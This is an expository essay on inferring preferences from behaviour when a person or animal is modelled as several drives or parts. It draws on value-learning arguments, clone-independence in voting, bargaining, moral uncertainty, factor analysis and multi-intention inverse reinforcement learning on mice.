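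An intervention could work for Felix if it changed the weights of his parts in a known way. Suppose tiredness doubles the weight of his second part and changes nothing else. We could then learn *R*₁ + 2*R*₂ from tired evenings and *R*₁ + *R*₂ from the rest. If we could measure both totals in the same units, we could subtract to get *R*₂. But we would first have to know that tiredness has this effect and doesn't also change what the parts want.

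We could also assume that one part cares only about effort and the other only about comfort. Then *h* can't depend on comfort, because the first part would then care about comfort, and it can't depend on effort, because the second part would then care about effort. If effort and comfort can vary independently, *h* must be a constant, which doesn't change either part's preferences. This settles the parts' preferences, but only because we assumed at the start what each part cares about.

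*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) explains that even infinite data generally don't determine each player's rewards in a game. An observer of a game can at least see which player did what. Felix's parts act through one body, so it is even harder to infer what each part wants.

### What people know about each other

People infer one another's preferences all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people too, and that people must therefore share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

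An AI might be able to learn to tell biases from preferences. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes two scenarios. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the labels allow the AI to make sense of everything else people have written about what they want. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are so entangled that the AI goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labeled examples. Without a basic grasp of what a preference is, it might read a psychology paper only as evidence that humans write such papers.

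Suppose the optimistic scenario is right, and an AI agrees with Felix's friends about every mistake he makes. It could learn his total but not *h*, because moving *h* from one part to the other doesn't change which of his choices are mistakes. To learn *h*, the AI would need shared assumptions about the parts. People seem to have fewer of those, since they divide one another in different ways, such as into drives, faculties or successive selves.

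A reader of Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since biases may affect the two differently. This could help an AI find the mistakes of a person with one set of preferences. But if Felix approves of running in the rain yet stays in to watch television, perhaps one part of him approves and another part chooses, so we would need some other reason to call the choice a bias.

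### Looking inside

The observer might learn more from how a person's mind works than from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is behaving as if his is better. If she bets, she may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may have the opposite goal, to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could read her algorithm, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and so tell which goal she has.

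This only works if we know which of her internal quantities stands for the cards. A follow-up post, also titled *Learning human preferences*, separates the problem into two steps. The first is to choose among the many algorithms that can produce the same behavior, and simplicity is a good guide for this. The second is to label the algorithm's components, which we can do in many ways even if we know the algorithm. Simplicity is a poor guide here, because the simplest labeling may call almost the whole algorithm "action selection" and leave "preferences" as a part that only passes information along. Armstrong suggests adding structural assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

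Internal access can give us a reason to prefer one division of Felix's behavior over another, which agreement about his mistakes can't. If his brain computed one score for fitness and another for comfort before adding them, that would favor the division by effort. We would still need to identify the two signals and assume that a part's preferences are whatever its signal represents. But if his brain computed only the total, *h* would not describe anything inside him. One commenter on the follow-up post similarly suggests that preferences may be something onlookers calculate from a mind's workings, not a component of the mind.

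### Many overlapping models

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about AIs that learn human values, Steiner goes further and gives up the search for one true model of a person. Even a thermostat can be modeled in several ways. Steiner would look for preferences in models that predict a lot for their size, and these models may describe different sorts of things. For example, the model in which someone likes dancing describes chunks of her day, such as dancing or taking the bus, while the model in which she likes the taste of sugar describes brief sensations.

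Steiner accepts that some of these models will contain subagents, since people do hide temptations from themselves and reward themselves for chores. But most will be simple patterns or larger models without separate agents. Steiner expects something like 10,000 overlapping entities, not the few dozen distinct ones that talk of subagents suggests. Someone who wants to save lives and also wants not to kill may be torn about a trolley problem, but these wants don't act like agents who agree to push the lever one way for a while and then the other.

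On this view, Felix's fitness and indoor parts can both be useful descriptions, and no fact about *h* is missing. A helper still has to decide what to do when the descriptions disagree. Steiner suggests, among other things, being cautious. If nine models of someone's taste give a meal 2 out of 10 and a tenth model gives it 1,000 out of 10, the helper shouldn't serve it just because the average is high. But the helper can't choose by being cautious if every *h* is allowed, because for any option, some *h* gives Felix a part that hates it. The helper would first need normative assumptions about which models are reasonable.

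Steiner would also consider how people want to be modeled. According to *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series, such a wish needs no deep justification. If Felix thinks of himself as torn between fitness and comfort, the helper could use that division because he prefers it, even if it matches nothing in his brain. The helper would have to infer this preference too from Felix's words and actions, and again might wonder whether he was mistaken or only one part of him was speaking. Steiner accepts some circularity here because an AI that learns values has to start somewhere.

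## Splitting one drive into several

A helper who accepts Felix's own division into fitness and comfort still has to choose its grain, or how finely it separates his drives. Comfort may be one drive or two, one for sleep and one for ease. Changing the grain can reverse the helper's advice.

Suppose Grace asks whether she should work or rest this evening. Her helper scores each option on each of her drives and adds up the scores. Work gets 1 for achievement and 0 for comfort, while rest gets 0 for achievement and 0.8 for comfort. The helper then decides that sleep and ease are different things, so it replaces comfort with two drives and gives rest 0.8 on each.

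| Drives and weights | Work | Rest | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement 1, comfort 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Work |
| Achievement 1, sleep 1, ease 1 | 1 | 1.6 | Rest |
| Achievement 1, sleep ½, ease ½ | 1 | 0.8 | Work |

A helper who only wanted to predict what Grace will do would not have this problem. If she works, the helper would lower the weights of sleep and ease until they matched her choice. How finely her drives are divided matters when the weights come from something other than her behavior, such as a principle that all of a person's parts count equally.

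Dividing comfort's weight between sleep and ease, equally or not, restores the first verdict. But this assumes that comfort and achievement should have started with equal weights. A helper who started with achievement, sleep and ease at weight 1 each, and later merged sleep and ease into comfort, would by the same reasoning give comfort a weight of 2 and advise Grace to rest. We could also split achievement into ambition and pride. Dividing weights this way keeps the advice the same when we split or merge drives, but it doesn't determine which set of drives to start from.

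If we count parts by finding the fewest rankings that fit Grace's choices, sleep and ease would be one part, but this method also merged the moral twin's two motives. If Steiner is right that something like 10,000 overlapping patterns describe a person, giving each pattern equal weight would favor whichever wants we described most often.

### Sharing out the evening

Grace could also divide her evening. If she works for a share *t* of it, achievement gets *t* and comfort gets 0.8(1 − *t*). John Nash's bargaining solution picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, compared with what each would get if they failed to agree. Suppose that is zero for both. The 0.8 multiplies every product equally, so it makes no difference, and we can maximize

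*t*(1 − *t*),

which is largest at *t* = ½. Out of six free hours, Grace works three.

If sleep and ease bargain separately, the product becomes *t*(1 − *t*)². Its slope is (1 − *t*)(1 − 3*t*), so the maximum is at *t* = ⅓, and Grace works for only two hours. With *k* copies of comfort, she works for 1/(*k* + 1) of the evening.

Unlike adding up scores, Nash's solution doesn't require a common unit for achievement and comfort, but it still requires a list of parties. As before, we can correct for the split by dividing comfort's weight, which here is a power, between sleep and ease. If each has power ½, the product is *t*(1 − *t*)^½(1 − *t*)^½, which is *t*(1 − *t*) again.

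Some rules give the same result when a drive is copied exactly, without any adjustment. In a committee where every member has a veto, like the pizza customer's, a copy vetoes only what the original already vetoes. Copies also make no difference under a rule that makes the lowest score as high as possible. For Grace, that rule sets *t* = 0.8(1 − *t*), so she works for 4/9 of the evening whether she has one drive for comfort or ten identical ones.

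But a new part that isn't a copy can change the result under this rule. Suppose the helper adds a part that scores a whole evening of rest at only 0.1. The rule then sets *t* = 0.1(1 − *t*), and Grace works for about 33 minutes out of six hours, because the part that gets the least out of resting determines the split.

### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem for decades. Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) begins with his campaign for class treasurer at age twelve. His opponent was a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle got 12 and Charlotte got 11.

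Tideman defines clones as a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outside candidate between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group, or which outsider wins if one does.

Plurality, which counts only first choices, fails this test because clones split their supporters' votes. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), candidate *a* beats *b* by 62 votes to 38. When a clone of *a* enters, the 62 votes split into 28 and 34, and *b* wins with 38.

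The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot, so adding a clone of a candidate can raise that candidate's score. Suppose the same 100 voters also rank a clone of *b*, which everyone places just below *b*. The 62 voters who prefer *a* give it 2 points each, for a total of 124. They give *b* 1 point each, and the other 38 voters give it 2 each, so *b* wins with 138. *Obvious Independence of Clones* states that adding clones this way can overturn any lead, however large, as long as at least one voter prefers *b*.

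The alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting, is independent of clones. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. If Charlotte's supporters had ranked Michelle second, Charlotte would have been eliminated first and Michelle would have beaten Tideman by 23 votes to 13. In general, an eliminated clone's votes go to the other clones until only one is left. The alternative vote is the one-winner version of the single transferable vote, which Freeman, Brill and Conitzer prove is the only runoff rule based on scoring that has an independence-of-clones property.

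Tideman also proposed a rule called ranked pairs. It compares the candidates two at a time and accepts the results in order, starting with the largest majority and skipping any result that contradicts those already accepted. He showed that clones don't affect its outcome except in some cases involving ties. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removed these exceptions by adding a tie-breaking rule. Two older rules, minimax and Young's, pass the test when clones come in pairs but can fail when they come in threes.

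These results don't directly solve Grace's problem, because Tideman's clones are candidates, whereas sleep and ease are more like voters. In an election, two voters with identical opinions should count twice, and the electoral register shows that there are two of them. Grace has no similar record to show whether sleep and ease are two drives or one.

Clones among the options can still affect Grace. If achievement and comfort vote by the Borda rule, work and rest tie with one point each. But if the helper lists rest as two options, a nap and an hour on the sofa, and both drives rank the nap above the sofa, work gets 2 points and the nap gets 3. So the advice can depend on how finely the helper divides the options, as well as on how the helper divides Grace into drives.

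Tideman's criterion also bears on Grace's parts if the parts themselves are the candidates, competing for control of what she does.

### Counting moral theories

Philosophers discuss such a contest when they ask what someone should do if she isn't sure which moral theory is true. Suppose she is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences, and 40 percent confident in deontology, the view that some ways of treating people are wrong even when the consequences would be better. One simple answer is to follow the theory she finds most probable. This answer is called My Favourite Theory, a name Gustafsson describes as disparaging.

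Her favorite theory is utilitarianism, unless she notices that it comes in several versions. If she finds three versions equally likely, each gets 20 percent and deontology becomes her favorite, because the versions split the vote as Michelle and Charlotte did.

Other rules give a theory more voting power if it is split. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives a trolley-problem example, in which an agent can switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, killing one person to save several. Each theory gets a voting budget equal to its probability, and a vote of strength *v* uses *v*² of that budget, so a theory with budget *w* can cast a vote of strength √*w*.

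| Theories | Votes for doing nothing | Votes for switching |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology 40%, utilitarianism 60% | √0.4 ≈ 0.63 | √0.6 ≈ 0.77 |
| Two deontologies 20% each, utilitarianism 60% | 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 | √0.6 ≈ 0.77 |

Both versions of deontology recommend the same things as the original, and their probabilities add up to the original 40 percent. Sharing the weight therefore isn't always enough. It worked for Grace because adding scores makes a drive's influence proportional to its weight. Here, a theory with budget *w* that is split into *k* equal versions casts a combined vote of √(*kw*), so with enough versions it can outvote any rival that isn't split.

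*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* addresses the problem by giving every theory the same budget and then multiplying its votes by its probability. Two versions of deontology with 20 percent probability each then have exactly the same influence as one with 40 percent. The paper treats the problem as serious because most ethical theories have countless variants, and some unusual case may always show that what looked like one theory is really two.

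### Drives that are nearly alike

That remedy protects against splitting only if the new versions have the same preferences as the old theory. Two versions of a theory, or two drives like sleep and ease, would hardly be worth telling apart if they never disagreed. Sleep and ease agree about work and rest, but they disagree if Grace can also stay up for a film. Suppose the film is in a language she is learning, so achievement values it slightly.

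| | Work | Bed | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sleep | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ease | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Achievement + comfort** | 1 | 0.8 | **1.1** |
| **Achievement + sleep + ease** | 1 | **1.6** | 1.1 |
| **Achievement + ½ sleep + ½ ease** | **1** | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Each way of counting now leads to different advice, and splitting comfort's weight between sleep and ease no longer restores the original verdict. It would if their average score matched comfort's on every option, but their average for the film is 0.4, while comfort's score was 0.8. Perhaps the helper was wrong about comfort, or perhaps sleep and ease don't cover everything that makes an evening comfortable.

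The helper could let the weights depend on how similar the two drives are. Suppose sleep and ease have a combined weight of 1 + *d*, shared equally, where *d* ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. In the original choice between work and rest, rest wins when 0.8(1 + *d*) is more than 1, which means *d* is above 0.25. The advice then depends on how we measure similarity, and we can't learn how to measure it from the choice between work and rest, because sleep and ease both favor rest.

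Near-clones are also a problem in elections. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, notes that exact clones are unlikely in an election with many voters, and uses two measures of how close two candidates come to being clones. One is the share of voters we would have to ignore for the two to be exact clones. The other is the average number of places by which voters separate them. The two can give different results, because a single voter who ranks one candidate at the top and the other at the bottom adds little to the share but a lot to the average.

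With 101 voters, one of Delemazure's examples looks like this:

- 50 voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*.
- 50 voters rank them *c*, *b*, *a*.
- One voter ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*.

Candidates *b* and *c* are exact clones, and *a* and *b* would be clones without the last voter. Suppose we require that when one of two near-clones wins, the other wins if the first withdraws. If *a* wins, *b* should win without *a*, but *c* beats *b* by 51 to 50. If *b* wins, *c* should win without *b*, but *a* beats *c*. If *c* wins, *b* should win without *c*, but *a* beats *b*. So no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can meet the requirement. A larger electorate doesn't help, because one voter in a million can cause the same problem.

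Exact clones are easier to handle because we can sort candidates into groups that every voter keeps together. Near-clones don't sort into such groups. In the example, *b* is next to *c* on every ballot and next to *a* on all but one, yet only one voter ranks *a* next to *c*. A person's drives could form a similar chain. Sleep is close to ease, and ease is close to fun, but sleep and fun can favor different choices, such as whether to stay home or go out on a Friday night.

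Delemazure also tries a weaker requirement, that we can remove at least one of the two near-clones without changing whether a near-clone wins or, if neither does, which outsider wins. With three candidates and no tie for first place, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, another method that ignores exact clones, always meet it. The alternative vote meets it if at most a third of the voters separate the pair. With four or more candidates, all three rules can fail however few voters separate the pair. In one election with 45 voters, only four separate *a* from *b*. Under the alternative vote, *a* wins when both run, but if either withdraws, an outsider beats the one that remains by 23 to 22. It is an open question whether any sensible rule does better with four or more candidates.

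Real votes are less worrying than these constructed ones. Delemazure examined Scottish local elections, figure skating judges' rankings and votes from deliberation experiments. The closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the less often removing one changed the outcome, especially under rules unaffected by exact clones. A helper might hope for a similar result when the drives for sleep and ease rarely conflict. But the elections had a fixed list of voters, so this evidence doesn't show how much weight to give two partly overlapping drives.

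### A whole with any number of parts

Lee and colleagues require the finer parts to average out to the part they replace. In their model, an agent's probabilities represent both what it tends to do and what it wants. If part *i* gives outcome *o* the probability *P*ᵢ(*o*) and has weight βᵢ, the whole person's probability is

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*,

where the weights add up to 1 and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric average. In logarithms it becomes a weighted sum like the one Grace's helper used, with log *P*ᵢ(*o*) as the part's score.

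Splitting a part is compatible if the new parts' weights add up to the old weight and their own weighted geometric average is the old part. A compatible split leaves the whole unchanged, because the powers recombine. If comfort has weight ½, and sleep and ease have weight ¼ each, then

sleep^¼ × ease^¼ = (sleep^½ × ease^½)^½,

which is comfort^½, up to a constant that *Z* absorbs. Sleep and ease can be as different as we like, as long as they average out to comfort. This solves the problem of the film by definition, but it doesn't show how much weight comfort should have had.

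It also leaves open what the parts are. Suppose Grace works on half of her evenings, goes to bed early on a quarter and watches a film on a quarter. With equal weights, each of these pairs of parts produces exactly those probabilities:

| Division | Part | Work | Bed | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Keen on work | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First | Indifferent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second | Likes work and bed equally | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
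| Second | Prefers the film to bed | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Multiplying the second pair's probabilities for each outcome gives 8/35, 2/35 and 2/35. The square roots of these products are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, which matches Grace's ratio of work to bed to film. The parts in this second division disagree about whether she goes to bed or watches a film, while no part in the first division cares which of the two she does.

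Lee and colleagues' proof that an agent can have any number of distinct parts explains why such pairs are easy to find. As long as the person gives every outcome a nonzero probability, we can freely choose all but one of the parts and solve for the last, which offsets the others' differences from *P*. With two equal weights, the last part is proportional to *P*² divided by the other part. With three, it is proportional to *P*³ divided by the product of the other two.

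We can even choose some of the parts in advance. Suppose someone believes that Grace has a part that dislikes work and gives work, bed and film probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. We add an indifferent part and a third part, and weight all three equally. To reproduce Grace's behavior, the third part must give work a probability of 48/51, bed 2/51 and film 1/51. Together, the three parts again choose work half the time. Watching how Grace spends her evenings therefore can't refute the claim that she has a part that dislikes work, because a part that strongly favors work can always offset it.

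Zero probabilities do limit how a person can be divided into parts. If any part with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the whole does too. So if Grace sometimes watches a film, none of her parts gives films zero probability, and if she never does, at least one of them must.

### When the person gains and her parts lose

A division that leaves Grace's behavior unchanged can still change who benefits from a plan. Lee and colleagues score an outcome for an agent by the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. An agent gains by joining a group if its average score is higher when the group decides than when the agent decides alone.

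Suppose Grace plans her evenings with a roommate who gives work a probability of 0.8 and gives bed and the film 0.1 each. With equal weights, they end up working with probability 2/3, and going to bed or watching a film with probability 1/6 each. Using base-2 logarithms, Grace scores work at −1 and the other two at −2. Her average score rises from −3/2 to −4/3, a gain of 1/6, or about 0.17. The effect on her parts depends on how we divide her.

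| Division of Grace | Work, bed, film | Part's gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0 |
| First | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| Second | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | +0.03 |
| Second | 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 | +0.07 |
| Third | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | −0.47 |
| Third | 4/5, 1/10, 1/10 | −0.40 |

All three divisions are compatible splits of Grace, so whichever we choose, she behaves the same way before and after she teams up with her roommate. But a helper who wants to know whether the arrangement is good for her parts would conclude, depending on the division, that it makes no difference to them, is good for both, or is bad for both. In the third division, one part wants less work than the shared plan provides and the other wants more.

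Lee and colleagues prove that the parts of an agent need not gain when the whole does. They take an agent that gains and split it so that one part gives some outcome a tiny probability, while the group still produces that outcome as often as before. As the probability this part gives the outcome approaches zero, the part's loss grows without limit. If the agent is split into exact copies instead, each copy gains exactly what the original did.

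One could use gains to narrow down the divisions. Lee and colleagues study wholes that have at least one division in which every part does strictly better under the whole than it would alone. They think of this as a condition for a stable coalition. Neither pair in the table of Grace's parts meets it when we compare the parts with Grace herself, since no part gains and at least one loses. In several situations, no division can meet it:

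- **Only two outcomes.** If Grace can only work or rest, the whole's probability of working lies between those of her two parts. If both parts lean toward work, the one that leans further loses. If one leans toward work and the other toward rest, both lose.
- **Averaging the probabilities directly.** This amounts to choosing a part at random to decide, as Ana's parts did. The result is more spread out than the parts are on average, so they can't all gain.
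- **A whole that is indifferent.** If the whole gives every outcome the same chance, no part can gain by belonging to it.

Some sets of parts also can't all gain, no matter how we weight them, such as parts that are each almost certain to pick a different outcome. Except in a special case, parts that are only slight variations on the whole can't all gain either. So we usually can't meet the condition just by copying Grace several times and changing each copy a little.

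With three outcomes, the condition can sometimes be met. Suppose one part of Grace gives work, bed and film the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and another swaps the last two probabilities. Each part alone would avoid work on 10 percent of evenings. When they are combined with equal weights, they avoid it on only 6.25 percent, because each restrains the other's favorite distraction. Both parts prefer work to either distraction, and both gain about 0.06.

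It isn't obvious that a person's parts need to meet this condition. A country can leave an alliance that makes it worse off, so the members' gains help explain why the alliance lasts. But Grace's drive for sleep can't leave her, and it is hard to say what it would do alone.

Even if we accept the condition, more than one division meets it. Two other parts, which give work, bed and film odds of 60 : 4 : 1 and 60 : 1 : 4, combine into the same Grace as the pair that gained 0.06. Both gain too, though only by about 0.02. Small adjustments to either pair that cancel out would leave her behavior unchanged and still let both parts gain, so infinitely many divisions of her meet the condition.

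## Algorithms that fit several drives to recorded behavior

Grace's helper assigned scores to her drives. Researchers who estimate drives from records of behavior also have to decide how many there are and how finely to separate them, but they can test some of their answers on new data. Psychologists have long used factor analysis for this. It explains many measured quantities in terms of a few hidden ones called factors.

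The data are usually many people's answers to a questionnaire, but one person can also answer the same questions every evening. Suppose Hugo rates how much he would like to do something energetic, see people, go dancing with friends, and run alone. With two factors, the model is

*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*f*₁ + *b*ᵢ*f*₂ + *e*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is his answer to question *i*, relative to his average. The strengths of the factors that evening are *f*₁ and *f*₂, and *e*ᵢ is noise. The numbers *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, called loadings, show how much the answer depends on each factor.

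| Question | Energy | Company | Training | Partying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something energetic | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| See people | 0 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dancing with friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Run alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

We can explain Hugo's answers either by energy and company or by training and partying. If the two factors in each pair are uncorrelated and everything is scaled to a variance of 1, we get the correlation between two answers by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. For "something energetic" and "dancing with friends", energy and company give 0.7 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.35. Training and partying give 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7, which is also 0.35. The other five correlations match too.

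The two pairs of drives fit equally well because training and partying are energy and company rotated by 45 degrees. On any evening, training is (energy − company)/√2 and partying is (energy + company)/√2. A rotation by any other angle would fit just as well, however many evenings Hugo recorded.

In 1935 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with "simple structure", in which each question depends strongly on a few factors and hardly at all on the others. This makes factors easier to name, but it is a convention, since every rotation fits the answers equally well. It also doesn't single out one rotation for Hugo, because under either pair of factors, two questions depend on one factor each and two depend on both. The drives he seems to have depend on which questions the psychologist asks. Without the last two questions, simple structure selects energy and company,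 and without the first two, it selects training and partying.

### Goal maps for a mouse

Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate drives from movements instead of answers. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe a mouse in a maze by several "goal maps", each of which gives every place a score. The reward of place *s* at time *t* is

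*r*ₜ(*s*) = α₁,ₜ*u*₁(*s*) + … + α_K,ₜ*u*_K(*s*),

where the *u*'s are the *K* maps and the α's are their weights at that moment. Ashwood and colleagues assume that the weights change gradually, as thirst and tiredness do.

This formula has the same form as factor analysis and much of the same freedom. Ashwood and colleagues point out that doubling a map and halving its weights leaves the rewards unchanged. We can also mix the maps as we mixed Hugo's factors. Suppose a mouse seeks water early in a run and its home later.

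| Division | Map | Score of water | Score of home | Early weight | Late weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By place | Water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| By place | Home | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| By contrast | Either place | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| By contrast | Water over home | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Apart from rounding, both divisions give water a reward of 1 and home a reward of 0 early on, and the reverse later. Dividing by place gives the mouse one drive that fades as another grows, while dividing by contrast gives it a steady drive to reach either place and a preference between them that reverses. The fitting method penalizes large scores and sudden changes in the weights, but it treats all the maps alike, so the penalties are the same for both divisions.

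### One drive at a time, or all at once

Switching models assume that a single drive is in charge at each moment. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, fit one to mice with an algorithm that works like this:

1. Guess a reward function for each drive.
2. For every recorded move, estimate the probability that each drive was in charge.
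3. Re-estimate each drive's reward function, giving each move a weight that depends on that probability.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction where the water drive goes left 90 percent of the time and the home drive 20 percent. If the two drives were equally likely to be in charge before the turn, the probability that the water drive was in charge is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. If earlier moves had made the home drive 70 percent likely, that probability would be 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66 percent. The estimated drives therefore depend partly on what the model assumes about switching.

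Zhu and colleagues assume that the next drive depends only on the current one. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) present SWIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. SWIRL also lets the next drive depend on where the animal is, and lets rewards depend on where the animal has just been. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) introduce PRISM in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. PRISM uses a small neural network that summarizes everything the animal has done so far.

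At every step, modular models instead add up the values that all the drives give to an action. Suppose someone is walking along a straight path and could pick up an object to her left.

| Direction | Path drive | Object drive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Slightly left | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Left | 0 | 4 | 4 |

She goes straight or left if the drives take turns and each picks its favorite direction, but slightly left if their values are added. A compromise like this can help distinguish the two kinds of model, as the chicken sandwich did for Emma. The goal maps are also added together, but with weights that change. If those weights could jump between 0 and 1, the sum would behave exactly like a model in which the drives take turns.

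Infinitely many reward functions that change over time fit the same behavior, even if we know the exact probability of every action at every moment. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study two assumptions for choosing among them. One is that the reward changes as few times as possible, and the other is that it combines as few features as possible.

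These assumptions can imply different numbers of drives. Suppose a mouse at a junction favors water over home by 7 to 1 in the first minute, is indifferent in the second, and favors home by 7 to 1 in the third. If the reward is constant between switches, fitting this behavior takes three reward functions, one for each minute. But a single feature, "water over home", is enough if its weight goes from 1 to 0 to −1. Shehab and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the fewest switches, but it can't determine whether the mouse has three drives or one that reverses.

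### How many drives fit a mouse

The four methods above that were built for mice have all been applied to the same experiment, so we can compare their results. Rosenberg and colleagues let ten thirsty mice roam a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. A port at the end of one corridor gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

Modelers usually estimate the drives from about 80 percent of the recordings and then score the model on the rest. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what the mouse did, so scores closer to zero are better. Adding a drive can nearly always improve the fit to the recordings used for estimation, but if the drive captures only chance patterns, it shouldn't improve the score on the remaining recordings.

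| Method | Recordings | Drives tried | Effect of adding drives | Drives reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal maps | 200 short runs | 1 to 4 | Held-out score starts to level off at two | Water, home |
| Zhu and colleagues' switching model | 200 short runs | 1 to 4 | Best at two after a penalty for extra parameters | Thirsty, tired |
| SWIRL | 238 sequences of 500 steps | 2 to 5 | Held-out score levels off after four | Water, home, explore |
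| PRISM | 238 sequences of 500 steps | 1 to 6 | Held-out score still rising at six | Water, home, explore |

Held-out prediction alone didn't determine the number of drives in any of these studies. When Ashwood and colleagues added a third goal map, it repeated the water map. When they simulated an animal with exactly two maps, models with two and three maps had equally high held-out scores. A redundant drive may not worsen predictions, so researchers have to decide to leave it out.

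Ke and colleagues call three drives the best fit in their main text. In their appendix, they report that the held-out score levels off only beyond four drives, and that they present three "for simplicity" because the fourth mostly splits exploration into two similar kinds. Three is a reasonable level of detail, but they didn't choose it based on the held-out score.

With PRISM, the scores for one to six drives are −0.87, −0.76, −0.65, −0.59, −0.55 and −0.52. If these are natural logarithms per move, the model typically gives the mouse's actual move a probability of 42 percent with one drive, 52 percent with three and 59 percent with six. Sheng and colleagues say the scores plateau at four drives. They choose three because the maze has two obvious goals, three drives seem to capture most of the behavior, and SWIRL's main results also use three.

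Sheng and colleagues had a harder choice with recordings of people steering robot arms, where the score rose from −1.81 with two drives to −0.82 with six and did not level off. They present four drives: approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the segments became too brief to interpret. They suggest that drives beyond the "true number" produce segments nobody can name. But perhaps people have more drives than we have names for, and we would need other evidence to know the true number.

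PRISM's scores may also favor extra drives because the network's input at each step in the maze includes the move the mouse makes at that step. If the held-out score uses the network's output directly, the model is given the move it is supposed to predict. The maze has four kinds of moves, so a model with four drives, each devoted to one kind, could score almost perfectly for any mouse by picking the drive that matches the move. PRISM's penalties for rapid switching make this harder but don't remove the problem.

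The number of drives also depends on which behavior the modelers keep, so the same ten mice can seem to have two drives or three. Ashwood and colleagues grouped similar runs together and discarded the rest, which left mostly trips to the water and back. Zhu and colleagues also used 200 short runs. Ke and colleagues used much longer sequences with more wandering in them, and found a drive to explore.

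SWIRL predicted behavior better when rewards depended on the last three or four places visited instead of the last two. A model may need fewer drives if each drive's rewards can depend on more of the past, because it can then explain a change of direction without a change of drive. For example, a mouse that has just drunk will leave the water port because no water is available for 90 seconds. We could describe this as a switch from its water drive to another drive, or as a single drive that values the port less after a visit.

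Zhu and colleagues studied nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The correct side switched once a mouse had learned it. After penalizing extra parameters, the researchers found that two and three drives were both reasonable choices. They chose three for "biological interpretability" and called them exploitation, exploration and disengagement. They consider being able to choose the number of drives an advantage, because researchers can pick the level of detail that suits their question.

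Ke and colleagues also analyzed 159 recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena, each reduced to a series of actions such as sniffing and grooming. They chose five drives because the score on held-out data leveled off at five. But five was the largest number they tried, so we can't tell whether a sixth would have improved the score.

### Rival models on the same data

A held-out score is more useful for comparing models that make different predictions. Zhu and colleagues compared their switching model with the gradually changing goal maps on the maze recordings. The switching model predicted the mice's behavior better, and adding drives improved it much more than it improved the goal maps. They conclude that animals' drives probably change in steps.

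This is some evidence for switching, but the models also differ in other ways. In a simulated test, Zhu and colleagues' method beat the goal maps even when each model had only one drive, and so had nothing to switch or blend. They attribute this to a better way of estimating rewards. Their reward functions can also depend on the mouse's action, whereas a goal map depends only on its location. A fairer test would compare models that differ only in how the drives combine.

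Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on SWIRL, also argue for blending in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*. They point out that a mouse can sniff while walking, and that grooming its side may combine a grooming pattern with a turning pattern. A model that gives every moment one label can't represent such overlap directly. Their model describes behavior as a changing mixture of "motifs". The mixture is again a sum of products, so we could rotate the motifs and adjust their weights without changing the model's predictions.

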